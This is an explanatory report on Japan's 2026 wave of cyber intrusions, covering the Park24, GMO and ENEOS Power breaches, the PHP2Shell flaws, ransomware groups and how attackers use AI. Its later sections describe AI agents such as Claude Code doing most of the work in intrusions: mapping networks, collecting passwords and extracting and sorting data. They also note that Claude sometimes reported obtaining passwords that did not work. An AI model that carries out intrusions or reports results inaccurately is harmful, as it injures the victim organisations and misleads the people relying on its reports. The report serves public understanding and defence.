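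On 16 October Park24 changed its policy so that staff would delete identity images immediately after checking them. About 1.6 million of the affected accounts included such images, according to Umebayashi's (梅林, 2026) *タイムズカー、退会後も7年間保管していた免許証画像を全削除へ 約660万アカウント分の漏えい受け*. A week later the company promised that by the end of the month it would delete every identity image it still held, according to Keitai Watch's (ケータイ Watch) *タイムズカー情報漏えい、“お見舞金”3000円支払いへ 本人確認書類は全削除* (2026). Deleting the images limits the damage from any future intrusion but doesn't affect the copies already taken.

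An outside investigation, whose results Park24 released on 23 October, found that 6,628,007 account records had leaked, very close to the first estimate. Investigators also found traces of 1,464,800 identity images leaving the system. The images were encrypted, which protects customers only if the intruder does not have the key. Park24 offered the equivalent of 3,000 yen to each customer whose images were affected and nothing to those who lost only details such as names and addresses, according to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *タイムズカー情報漏えい、免許証画像146万件流出でお見舞金3000円 特損55億円*. The company booked an extraordinary loss of 5.5 billion yen, about a seventh of its forecast net profit. If each image belonged to a different customer, the payments alone would total 4.4 billion yen.

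Three days after the intrusion, Park24 had not published the cause or the intruder's route. Its timeline makes the response easy to follow, but other companies could not have used it to check whether they had the same weakness.

### GMO Internet Group

GMO's Onamae.com Desktop Cloud rents remote desktops on GMO's servers to people who trade foreign currencies. Customers can leave trading software running there day and night. If the software is logged in, an intruder who controls the server may be able to place orders without breaking into the broker's systems.

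On 19 October a customer reported suspected unauthorized trades to GMO. The next day the company confirmed that an outsider had installed programs on some customers' servers, according to RYT9's *ผู้บริหาร GMO ออกโรงขอโทษปมข้อมูลลูกค้ารั่วไหล ประกาศลดเงินเดือน* (2026). GMO disclosed the intrusion on 21 October and suspended the service.

The known damage then grew. A spokesperson said that the attackers had compromised all of the service's servers and that every user could be affected, according to Claims Journal's *Trading Platform Rocked by Japan Hack, $50 Million Ransom* (2026). There could be as many as 27,000 servers, according to 24matins' *GMO Internet appelle ses clients à la prudence après une intrusion* (2026). At a press conference on 2 November, GMO put the total at more than 26,000 "cases", according to Kageyama's *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches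 and promises compensation* (2026). The two figures may count the same thing, but a "case" could be a server, a customer or a disputed trade, which would imply very different amounts of harm.

Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said in late October that five foreign exchange firms had reported affected customers and that she knew of no new unauthorized trades. By 2 November, GMO was referring to dozens of securities firms and other businesses.

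The size of the ransom demand is also unclear. On 25 October, Mimura reported that someone claiming responsibility had demanded $1 million (*GMO「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」へのサイバー攻撃でハッカーが犯行声明、100万ドル（約1億5,700万円）を要求 顧客PCへの情報窃取も主張*, 2026). GMO's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, put the demand at $50 million in a statement dated the same day, and Japan Today reported that the deadline had been the previous Wednesday, the day GMO announced the breach. The attackers may have raised their demand, or two different people may have made separate demands. The $50 million figure is better supported because it comes from the company that received the demand.

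Mimura also reported a claim that the attackers had taken information from customers' own computers. He examined six logs the attacker had published and considered this possible. If a remote desktop connection is set to share files on the user's machine with the server, an intruder on the server can sometimes access them. This would explain why GMO asked customers to scan their computers for viruses, back up their files, and then unplug and switch off their devices.

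GMO refused to pay. On 27 October someone published personal information that appeared to belong to one of its customers, according to *GMO Internet Chief Admits Security Flaws over Unauthorized Access* (2026). By the next day the site was offline and the Tokyo police had placed the customer under protection, according to RYT9. One published record is weak evidence of how much data the attackers hold, because it could be a sample from a large collection or most of what they had.

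The attackers had also threatened a ransomware attack. GMO had still not confirmed one on 28 October, but by 2 November it acknowledged that they had deployed ransomware.

Several customers told Japanese reporters that they had lost large sums through trades they had not made, and by 31 October victims were publicly demanding an explanation, according to *Forex Scam Victims Demand Answers after GMO Internet Attack* (2026). Kumagai confirmed at the press conference that customers had lost assets because of the intrusion. GMO promised to compensate them and to pay every customer 5,000 yen as a goodwill gesture. Kumagai took a 30 percent pay cut for three months. The company also offered $1 million for information leading to the attackers' arrest, and had received more than 400 submissions by the week before the press conference.

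On 24 October, GMO asked the government to use its new active cyber defense powers to disrupt the source of the attack. The government declined to comment on the case or possible suspects.

GMO's most damaging admission, reported in News On Japan's *GMO President Apologizes Over Cyberattack*, was that it had not adequately dealt with weaknesses the group's own specialists had identified two years earlier. GMO sells cybersecurity services, so it could not easily blame a lack of expertise.

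In the week GMO disclosed the attack, its security arm said that intruders had used Artex, a Chinese AI tool for testing defenses, in several recent hacks of Japanese companies, but 24matins found no confirmed link between Artex and the GMO intrusion. Specialists had already found the weaknesses without an attacker's AI, though the intruders may still have used AI to find or exploit them again.

### ENEOS Power

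The breach at ENEOS Power, which sells electricity to homes and small businesses, affected 57 people. The company published unusually exact details, and the dates of the breach show how misleading a cluster of announcements can be.

The intruder had access from 19:04 on 19 October until 5:11 the next morning, according to ENEOS Power's notice of 28 October. The company learned of the theft nearly a week later, at about 1:30 on 27 October. It then blocked outside access to some of its websites, including customer pages, and said it would contact the 57 customers individually.

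Each record included the customer's name and address, contract number, electricity use, amount billed and next payment date. It also included the number that identifies the point where the grid supplies the building, which customers often need when they switch supplier. A fraudulent caller could use these details to pose convincingly as the electricity company. The intruder also got the login IDs and passwords for customers' accounts, but not bank account or card numbers. Unlike Park24, ENEOS Power did not say that it had stored the passwords in an unreadable form, so anyone who had reused one elsewhere had reason to change it.

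The privacy commission counts this breach and the Times Car breach as one report each, although the Times Car breach involved more than 100,000 times as many accounts.

ENEOS Power, the energy regulator and NTT Smile Energy all discovered or suffered an intrusion on 27 or 28 October, but the intrusion at ENEOS Power had ended a week before the other two took place. None of the three has reported a connection. Given that gap, the timing gives little reason to suspect a coordinated campaign against the energy sector, though a single attacker could still have been working through a list of targets.

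### What the cases have in common

Only ENEOS Power's case has dates for the start of the intrusion, its discovery and its disclosure. Six of the ten cases in the table have no start date, so the table cannot show how many of October's announcements concerned older intrusions.

Explanations of how intruders got in are just as scarce. KDDI Web Communications and NTT Smile Energy both blamed a software vulnerability, and GMO admitted to security flaws. Sejiyama compiled a wider set of web-system leaks, and in 65 of the 81 cases since July, the victims' announcements gave too little information for him to classify the cause. In 11 of the 81 cases, the data was limited to names, contact details and similar information. He was struck by how little these thefts were worth, which suggested to him that the intruders were taking whatever they could reach.

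In four of the ten cases, the breach began with or passed through a supplier: KDDI's mail system, Daiwa's contractor, IDC Frontier's cloud and GMO's rented servers. The affected customers had little control over the security of those systems. Several other victims ran their own public-facing web systems, the kind of target covered by the National Cybersecurity Office's 9 October warning to businesses holding large amounts of personal data, according to Keitai Watch. GMO's was the only case in which anyone publicly claimed responsibility.

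None of the ten cases includes stated evidence that the intruder used AI. In nine, neither the victim's notice nor the press reports mention the attacker using it. In the GMO case, the only relevant statement is that nobody had confirmed a link to Artex.

The press nevertheless presented some of these incidents as examples of AI-powered attacks. Anderson and colleagues begin their article by describing an intense wave of such attacks, citing the breaches at GMO and the energy regulator's website as examples. Martins connects the Japanese regulator's advice on driver's licenses to reports that hackers had used AI against nine banks, but the Reuters story behind that claim is about South Korea.

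The stronger claims about AI use concerned the wave of breaches as a whole. In the statement that Japan Today reported, GMO's security arm did not name the companies it believed Artex had been used against. Sejiyama said there was "no doubt" that attackers were using AI extensively, but he was judging from the circumstances and did not point to a particular victim, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*.

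The victims did not mention AI, which is weak evidence that the attackers did not use it. Breach notices are meant to tell people what happened to their data and what might follow, and a company can meet that duty without discussing the attacker's tools. Most of these companies had not even explained how the intruder got in.

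## How the intruders got in and who they were

The few victims' notices that give times and causes fit a common sequence, as do agencies' alerts. An intruder finds a target, breaks in, gains broader access rights, copies data, and then demands money or sells the data.

Finding a target can be almost entirely automatic. Programs try one internet address after another and record which software responds. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that decoy servers logged 30,163 such sessions between 21 and 28 October 2026, all looking for the same pair of flaws.

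At first, an intruder has only the rights of the account or program they have taken over, which may not be enough to control the server. To gain more rights, they look for an administrator's password or exploit a second vulnerability. They then move to other machines on the network. At Askul, the intruder probably started with an administrator account and so had wide rights from the beginning.

An intruder who only wants a customer list can often skip this stage, because a shop's web system needs access to its customer database. These thefts can be quick, and ENEOS Power's intruder had access for about ten hours. A ransomware attack usually takes more preparation, because the attacker wants to encrypt many machines at once, ideally including the backups.

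The attackers at GMO chose extortion. Others use stolen data to commit fraud, or sell it to people who do. News On Japan reported that in September, people who had booked accommodation received emails that quoted their real reservations and told them to re-enter their card details or pay urgently.

### Ways in

The best figures on entry routes cover ransomware, because the National Police Agency asks victims how the intruder got in. In 2024, 55 of the 100 victims who could answer named VPN equipment, which staff use to connect to the company network from outside. Another 31 named remote desktop, which lets someone operate an office computer from elsewhere. Akinai's overview of the first half of 2026 also listed VPNs, along with contractors, as the ways in.

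The police categories identify the equipment intruders came through but not how they got past it. An intruder can get through a VPN with a stolen password or by exploiting an unpatched flaw. A second login step, such as a code from an authentication app, stops many intruders who have only a password, but a flaw needs a patch, and sometimes none exists yet. Mimura (三村, 2026), in *週刊CSIRTブリーフィング*, reported in mid-October that attackers were exploiting such "zero-day" flaws in products from BeyondTrust and Ivanti, which both sell remote-access software.

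There are no comparable figures for the web-system leaks that drove much of the 2026 rise, because most of the announcements Sejiyama reviewed gave too little detail. The pseudonymous blogger bizfix (2026) says in *PHPの脆弱性「php2shell」、総理の呼びかけから50時間* that JPCERT/CC pointed to several methods, including entry through contractors and abuse of the APIs through which phone apps request data from a company's server. If the server does not properly check who is making a request, an outsider may be able to read customers' records. The blog is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the kinds of companies affected, many of which ran apps or membership sites.

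Some exposures needed no sophisticated attack. Mimura cited two examples from the same week, the airline Skymark and a company called Hanowa, where settings had long been wrong and contractor management was also at issue.

Entry through a contractor overlaps with all the other routes, because the intruder still needs a password or a flaw to get into the contractor's systems. A tally that lists "contractor" and "stolen password" as separate categories mixes where the intruder entered with how, and the Askul intrusion would belong under both.

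### The October flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. On 21 October 2026 its developers released patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. They had rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's (日本時事新聞) *PHPの深刻な欠陥「PHP2shell」 IPA、VPN機器など組み込み製品も更新を* (2026).

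Both flaws were in the code PHP uses to manage memory and recover from errors. One flaw occurred when a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave partly prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The other could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request might then use. Nearly every request to a PHP site passes through this code, so a faulty fix could have broken much other software.

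That difficulty helps explain the long delay described in The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer found the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time, and the security team, which worked by consensus, struggled to choose between several imperfect fixes. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure". The flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the developers published the patches the next day.

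Wiz found that every version since PHP 5.4 had at least one of the flaws. The developers released full updates only for the four series they still support. For three older series, they released minimal fixes as source code. According to bizfix, the security company Qualys estimated that about 110 million PHP installations worldwide, 71 percent of the total, were running unsupported versions.

Many organizations also use PHP without knowing it. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that issues security advice, warned that VPN devices and security products often contain it. Owners of these products cannot install a new version of PHP themselves and must wait for the manufacturer to supply one. Operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

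Prime Minister Takaichi posted a call to install the patches at 9:55 p.m. on 21 October, about an hour before they came out in Japan. By the next day, the finance and health ministries had suspended parts of their websites. Mizuho Bank and Daiwa Securities were carrying out emergency maintenance, MUFG Bank had stopped online applications for investment trust accounts, and about 60 websites of the JR West railway group were down, according to Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026). The airline Skymark stopped accepting refunds and changes, and JR Shikoku's passengers could not look up train times on its site. The Japanese Bankers Association had found no effect on settlement between banks, according to Qian's (钱, 2026) *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务*.

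A bank in Mizuho's position had little choice but to take vulnerable systems offline. PHP's developers suggested settings that would block some attacks but warned that only the update was safe. A bank has to test an update before relying on it, and bizfix reported that two of the four new versions caused some programs to crash. If the bank left the old version online during testing, anyone who worked out the attack could use it against the bank. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised organizations that could not update immediately to disconnect the affected systems. Governments and companies elsewhere did the same, according to AsiaOne's *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet* (2026).

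The sites that went offline that week were therefore mostly taken down as a precaution. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said on 22 October that the government had received no reports of damage, and IPA said on 27 October that it knew of no attack damage in Japan. JPCERT/CC's *PHPにおける複数の脆弱性（CVE-2026-109618、CVE-2026-109619）に関する注意喚起* (2026), last updated on 20 November, does not name a Japanese victim either.

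Valtec, a Japanese company that supplies shops and offices with business systems, announced a likely leak on 22 October and blamed the PHP flaws. According to bizfix, it corrected this the next day, saying the intruder had exploited a vulnerability in Valtec's own service.

The dates also count against PHP2Shell as a general explanation. The earliest known attempt to exploit it came on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Times Car had detected its intruder three weeks earlier, and the jump in reports to the privacy commission had already begun. PHP2Shell could have caused those breaches only if someone had used it for weeks or months without leaving any trace that investigators have reported. That isn't impossible, and Amazon, which recorded the early attempt, advised organizations to check their logs from before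 the disclosure (ITmedia NEWS, 2026, *PHP2Shell、公表4日前に悪用の試み 「公表日より前にさかのぼって調査を」とAmazon*). The intrusion at ENEOS Power began on 19 October, so PHP2Shell could have been involved, but there is no public evidence of a connection.

Attackers did succeed abroad. JPCERT/CC relayed a report by the security company Dream that an attacker had studied one firewall product and written attack code for its different versions. The code used the PHP flaws to get in and a flaw in the Linux operating system to gain higher privileges. The attacker then apparently tried to move from the firewalls into the networks behind them. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) attributes the campaign to hackers linked to China and counts 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries.

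Such successes seem to have been rare in the first week. By 28 October GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws and only two successes, both from the same address and against GreyNoise's own decoys. JPCERT/CC explained that an attacker has to adapt the code to the PHP version and the way each server uses memory, so no single request works everywhere. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account.

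On 19 November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). As of the next day, JPCERT/CC knew of no attacks using the newly disclosed flaws.

### Qilin, LockBit and their affiliates

Ransomware groups such as Qilin and LockBit work somewhat like franchises. The operators write the malicious software, run the leak site and provide a place to negotiate with victims. Largely independent affiliates break into companies and use the software there. Some affiliates buy stolen passwords or ready-made access from other criminals, so a third party may have broken in first.

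The ransomware's operator and the affiliate who carries out the attack split the ransom. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with developing and running LockBit, and alleged that he typically took 20 percent of each payment, leaving the rest to the affiliate.

A ransomware group often posts a few stolen files on its leak site as proof and sets a deadline for payment. A company with good backups can restore its systems without the attacker's key, but the group can still publish the stolen files. Groups also use their leak sites to attract new affiliates, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Victims who pay quickly may never be listed, so the number of names on a site is not a reliable count of attacks.

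This division of labor makes the groups hard to shut down. An international police operation that included Japan seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, but the group resumed its attacks. Affiliates can also move to another group.

When Qilin named Asahi on its leak site, it showed which group was demanding money, but not who had entered Asahi's network or from which country.

### Who was behind the 2026 attacks

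Tom Kellermann, head of threat research at TrendAI, a unit of the Japanese security company Trend Micro, has given the most specific public view of who the attackers were. He told Anderson and colleagues that many of the 2026 attacks on Japan can be attributed to prominent Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin. He said these groups are suspected of sometimes working with North Korean hackers.

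Kellermann works for Trend Micro, which sells protection against these attackers, so he has a commercial interest in how the public sees them. The company also sees many attacks that never reach the press, and he may well have evidence he cannot publish. But "many" and "some instances" are hard to check, and "Russian-speaking" doesn't establish that the attackers live in Russia or work for its government.

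North Korean involvement is plausible because a North Korean hacker can evidently act as a Qilin affiliate. Microsoft reported in March 2025 that a North Korean state group it calls Moonstone Sleet had begun to use Qilin's ransomware against a small number of organizations. That finding is not evidence that a North Korean affiliate used it in Japan in 2026.

*Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), from Recorded Future, another security vendor, lists persistent threats to Japan in general: Chinese intelligence gathering, North Korean operations to raise money, and Russian espionage. The two companies agree that North Korea wants money, but the Russian threat Recorded Future lists is spying, while Kellermann was talking about criminals who want ransoms. Recorded Future did not attribute the autumn breaches to anyone.

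Japanese officials have been more reserved, as in the GMO case, but they have named attackers before when they had the evidence. In December 2024 the National Police Agency and the FBI blamed a North Korean group, TraderTraitor, for stealing about $308 million in bitcoin from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. They said one of the hackers had posed as a recruiter to reach an employee of the exchange's software supplier. Kellermann's general statement is much weaker evidence than the agencies' detailed account.

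Even if he is right, his explanation may account for only part of the rise. Ransomware grew modestly compared with thefts from web systems, which Sejiyama thinks other attackers carried out. The people who took most of the customer lists remain unidentified.

### Why Japan might be an easy target

Qilin has called Japan "one of the countries with the weakest computer security in the world", according to News On Japan. Qilin is a poor judge because it profits from frightening its victims, but security specialists make milder versions of the same criticism, usually pointing to old systems, outsourced IT and a shortage of specialists. Japanese companies had the same problems in 2025, so these problems help explain why intrusions succeed, but are a weaker explanation for the rise in intrusions after June.

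The PHP episode is direct evidence of how hard old systems can be to repair. The operators of two games, including the travel game World Quest, closed them permanently because the flaws were too difficult to deal with, and the games company Cygames expected maintenance on another title to last more than a week, according to bizfix. IPA said the usual obstacles are missing documents from when the system was built, the departure of the people responsible for it, and an expired maintenance contract. It advised organizations that could not find the staff and money for repairs to consider reducing a system's functions or closing it.

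This evidence does not show that Japan's systems are older than other countries'. Qualys's figure for unsupported PHP is worldwide, and 32 British government services were also unavailable that week, mostly as a precaution. In *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, Paganini (2026) concludes from three attacks that old systems and weak security remain central to how hackers succeed, but three cases cannot support a comparison between countries.

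There is better evidence that Japan differs in its use of outsourcing. An IPA comparison based on data from around 2015 found that about 72 percent of Japan's IT engineers worked for IT companies, against about 35 percent in the United States, where most worked for the businesses that used the systems. The figures are old, but this arrangement changes slowly. A Japanese retailer is more likely than an American one to depend on a supplier to tell it what software it runs, install patches and notice an intruder. One successful attack on a supplier can also affect hundreds of clients, as at IDC Frontier.

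A small shop that hires a competent hosting company may be much safer than one that runs its own server. This benefit doesn't appear in breach reports because nobody announces the intrusions that a supplier prevented. The evidence shows that a failure at a supplier affects many companies, but not that they would have suffered fewer intrusions if they had kept the work in-house.

Estimates of the staff shortage come mainly from surveys. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated in 2023 that Japan needed about 110,000 more specialists than it had. It put the American shortage at more than 480,000, which is larger even per person, so the shortage alone does not make Japan an easier target than the United States. Hiring more specialists helps only if managers act on their findings, which GMO admitted it had not adequately done.

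## What AI does for an intruder

Criminals automated much of their work long before chatbots existed. Their programs scanned the internet for vulnerable devices, tried millions of stolen passwords and sent fake bank emails. Hayato Sasaki, a threat analyst at JPCERT/CC, writes in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (佐々木, 2026) that AI adds less to these automated jobs than to jobs that used to take a skilled person's time. He wrote the commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies in May 2026, before the autumn wave.

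Some intruders ask a chatbot for a translation or code and do the rest themselves. Others use an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a series of steps with little human direction. In most of the documented cases, a person chose the targets and corrected the model when it made mistakes.

### Writing in Japanese

To pose convincingly as a Japanese bank, a foreign criminal once needed someone who could write formal Japanese. Many did without, and their clumsy grammar gave the emails away. Ransomware groups needed to keep up a longer conversation, first to convince a company that they held its data and then to agree on a price. A researcher at a British defense and security institute said in News On Japan's 13 October article that the language barrier used to make Japan a difficult target. AI now lets a gang negotiate in Japanese almost instantly.

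This language-barrier argument became a standard explanation for the attacks. Experts cited by Anderson and colleagues said AI agents and open-source hacking tools had helped criminals get past the barrier. Taniguchi (タニグチ, 2026) went further in *日本へのサイバー攻撃が急増､AIが｢黒幕｣なのか？* and called AI the mastermind behind the threat.

Sasaki had questioned the argument five months earlier. He accepts that it may hold for indiscriminate phishing, but points out that breaking into a company's network takes almost no Japanese. A flaw in PHP works the same way whatever language the website is in, and so do the commands an intruder types after getting in. The language barrier helped protect employees and customers from being fooled, but did little to protect servers. An intruder who copies a customer database through a software flaw may need Japanese only afterwards, to threaten the company or defraud the people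 on the list.

Phishing in Japan has grown. Reports to the Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry body, rose from about 1.2 million in 2023 to about 1.7 million in 2024. The email-security company Proofpoint counted more than 172 million messages in January 2025 from users of a single phishing kit, CoGUI, which mainly targeted Japan. These counts don't measure how well the criminals wrote or how many people they fooled.

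The growth could also come from ready-made phishing kits rather than AI. JPCERT/CC's *JSAC2026 -Day 2-* (2026) summarizes a talk on phishing services that give customers a control panel for building fake sites, managing domains and collecting what victims type in. Some panels can get around one-time passwords. A criminal who rents one needs little technical skill, even without AI.

Writing good Japanese is also only part of what a fraudster has to do. The fraudster still has to send the message from somewhere and link to a fake site, which a mail filter or a careful reader may spot. The emails that reached hotel guests in September were persuasive largely because they quoted real reservations. A chatbot could have written the polite phrasing, but the criminals had to steal the booking details.

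### Researching targets

Before approaching a company, a careful attacker finds out who works there, which suppliers it uses and what software it runs. Much of this information is public but takes time to read. A language model can summarize hundreds of pages in minutes and draft a message to a particular employee.

Google reported in February 2026 that state-linked groups were using its Gemini models in this way. According to Sasaki's summary, two China-linked groups, UNC6418 and Temp.HEX, used Gemini to choose and research targets, while Iran's APT42 and North Korea's UNC2970 used it to improve how they deceived people. Google already tracked these groups, so it could connect the Gemini accounts to known attackers, which a company that sees only a suspicious prompt usually can't do.

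In the DMM Bitcoin theft of 2024, a North Korean hacker posed as a recruiter to reach an employee of a supplier. Keeping up a believable correspondence like that takes less work with a chatbot, and one operator could run many at once, though nobody has said that this hacker used one.

AI summaries sometimes contain errors, so an attacker who doesn't check them may write to someone who left the company years ago. AI models are also less useful for the technical side of the search, which ordinary scanning programs do faster and at lower cost.

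### Finding vulnerabilities and writing attack code

Specialists used to spend weeks or months looking for an unknown flaw in widely used software, and often found none. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of new vulnerabilities. Sasaki treats this as evidence that AI can make the opening phase of an advanced attack more efficient.

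Most criminals don't need a new flaw, because many organizations are slow to patch known ones. When a developer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw it fixes. An AI model can speed up that comparison and help write a program to exploit the flaw, which leaves companies less time to install the patch.

Getting the attack to work on real machines is harder. For example, few of the early attempts to exploit the PHP flaws succeeded. A model can help adapt the code, but it needs details of how each server is set up, and a failed attempt may crash the program or alert the operator.

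Attackers can find some of their most useful information without discovering a new flaw. They look for configuration files, which can contain the address and password of a company's database and which administrators sometimes leave publicly accessible. They also take phone apps apart to learn how to send their own requests to the APIs behind them. Skilled analysts could always do this, but a model that reads code can do much of the tedious part for someone less skilled. JPCERT/CC found app-analysis tools on suspected attack servers in the autumn of 2026, and investigators believe the attackers used what they learned to try to get in through server interfaces, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

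"AI malware" can mean two things. Usually a criminal has asked a model to write the program, which then runs like any other. Sasaki notes that researchers found signs of this in a backdoor used by Konni, a group linked to North Korea. In the rarer kind, the malware contains instructions for a model and has it write part of the code during the attack. Trend Micro's *AI駆動型マルウェアとは何か?* (2025) gives two examples from the summer of 2025, LAMEHUG and PromptLock, though PromptLock turned out to be a university research prototype. Such programs must reach a model while they run, which gives defenders something extra to look for.

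Google concluded in its February report that AI had not yet brought a revolutionary change in malware. OpenAI had reached a similar view in its October 2025 threat report, finding that attackers mostly added AI to existing methods to work faster. Both companies sell the models in question and have a reason to play down the danger, but they also had direct access to what users typed, which few outside researchers have.

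### Running several steps as an agent

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organizations worldwide. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state backed the attackers.

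According to Sasaki, the operators chose the targets, and Claude then researched several of them at once, mapped their systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and tested it. With an operator's approval, it collected passwords inside the network and worked out which systems each one opened. It then queried databases, extracted data and sorted the results. It documented every stage so that another operator could take over.

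Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in the attacks, according to California Insider's *Anthropic Says Chinese Hackers Used AI to Attack 30 Organizations*. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. But people still chose the victims and decided when to go further into a network, so the estimate is a better measure of AI's share of the labor than of its control over the attacks. The attackers broke into only a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

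Sasaki worried most about the work an intruder does inside the network. Breaking in is comparatively easy to automate because many organizations use the same VPN device, and an attack on one will often work on the next. But every network is different inside, so an intruder has to explore it, find a route to the valuable machines and avoid detection, which used to require people with years of practice. The shortage of such people limited how many advanced attacks a group could run, and that limit weakens if AI agents can do the exploring.

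He compares this with the growth of ransomware after 2019. The affiliate system let people with modest skills take part in serious attacks. The number of attacks then grew faster than the number of specialists who could investigate them.

Later cases are less dramatic than Anthropic's. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker operating from Zhuhai in China who used an agent built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to research targets and list their vulnerabilities. The agent stalled at the targets' login checks, and the attacker continued by hand, using the information it had collected. Trend Micro describes a group that used an agent mainly as an assistant. The agent set up hidden connections, installed a backdoor and inspected logs, while the operators watched and interrupted it when it went off course.

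An unreliable AI agent can still be worth using against a company that isn't watching its logs, because an attacker loses little by trying again unless the victim notices. Russian-speaking hackers used Cursor, an AI coding tool, against seven companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Many of the commands failed at first, but the hackers refined their instructions until some worked.

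### Artex and the attack servers of autumn 2026

Most of the tools that investigators linked to the Japanese attacks were built for penetration testing, the break-ins that companies commission to find weaknesses in their own systems. Testers perform many of the same steps as criminals but have the owner's permission, which a program cannot reliably check.

GMO's security arm announced on 19 October that it had confirmed the use of one such tool, Artex, on a system used to attack Japanese companies. It linked about 20 targets to that system and found six more attack systems that used AI, according to EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026).

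eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reported that the investigators also identified eight companies that had disclosed breaches. If all eight were among the 20 or so targets, the overlap would be hard to attribute to chance. Even then, it would be unclear whether Artex found the way in or the attackers used it alongside a stolen password or another tool.

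In *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), Trend Micro's TrendAI unit examined three sets of attack infrastructure aimed at Japan and reported that Artex was not the only tool involved. One attacker had connected 44 AI agents to automate the work from reconnaissance to data theft. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that the researchers found attackers had tested at least 19 organizations for vulnerabilities, at least 16 of them in Japan. Some of these organizations may have kept the attackers out.

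According to its blog, JPCERT/CC issued an alert about the intrusions on 8 October and published a report on AI-assisted attacks in Japan on 21 October. Two days later it added attacks with AI penetration-testing tools to the alert as a fifth type, naming a platform called Cairn. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加* that the attackers probed public web applications and targeted WSUS servers, which distribute Microsoft updates to the computers inside an organization. An intruder who controls a WSUS server may be able to send malicious software to all of those computers. JPCERT/CC described these as attempts and did not say how many succeeded.

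By mid-November, JPCERT/CC and foreign security companies had found about 1,000 suspected attack servers that had been online since October, and JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted Artex or similar tools, The Straits Times reported. They appeared to be used to search for vulnerabilities and try to steal configuration files. One server had traces of an Anthropic programming tool.

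A thousand servers could belong to far fewer attackers, since one person can rent dozens. The servers were aimed at websites around the world, so their number does not measure attacks on Japan. The finding is strong evidence that attackers were using AI tools widely that autumn, but it cannot show how quickly the practice had grown, because the investigation began only in early October and there is no earlier figure for comparison. Ken Sajo, an analyst at the center, said attackers were still at an early stage in using AI and that he expected more sophisticated attacks.

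### Sorting stolen data

An intruder who copies a company's shared drive may get hundreds of thousands of files, most of them worthless. A person used to have to search them for contracts, passwords and financial records, which put foreign gangs that could not read Japanese at a disadvantage. A model can translate and summarize the files immediately, so the argument that AI lowers the language barrier is stronger for this step than for the break-in.

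Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes research by Gambit Security on three unrelated attackers who used AI during intrusions, partly to identify valuable business information. In late June 2026, one of them, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code during intrusions into six organizations, including an Australian energy utility. In an earlier case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, a criminal used Claude in a campaign to extort at least 17 organizations and directed the attack throughout. Claude analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to help decide how much to demand.

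The largest claim concerns Mexico. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that an attacker who used Claude, with additional help from ChatGPT, had obtained about 195 million taxpayer records along with data on residents. Gambit, which investigated the attack, attributed it to one operator and counted nine government agencies among the victims. Sasaki notes that the national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco both denied a breach, and the government had published no detailed account by May. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the total must include duplicates, old entries or records that do not belong to individuals.

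Much of what the public knows about how intruders work with AI agents comes from Gambit, which also investigated the hackers who used Cursor. Gambit could describe its cases in detail because it obtained the session logs. Attackers who protect their logs better are missing from this evidence, and they may use AI differently.

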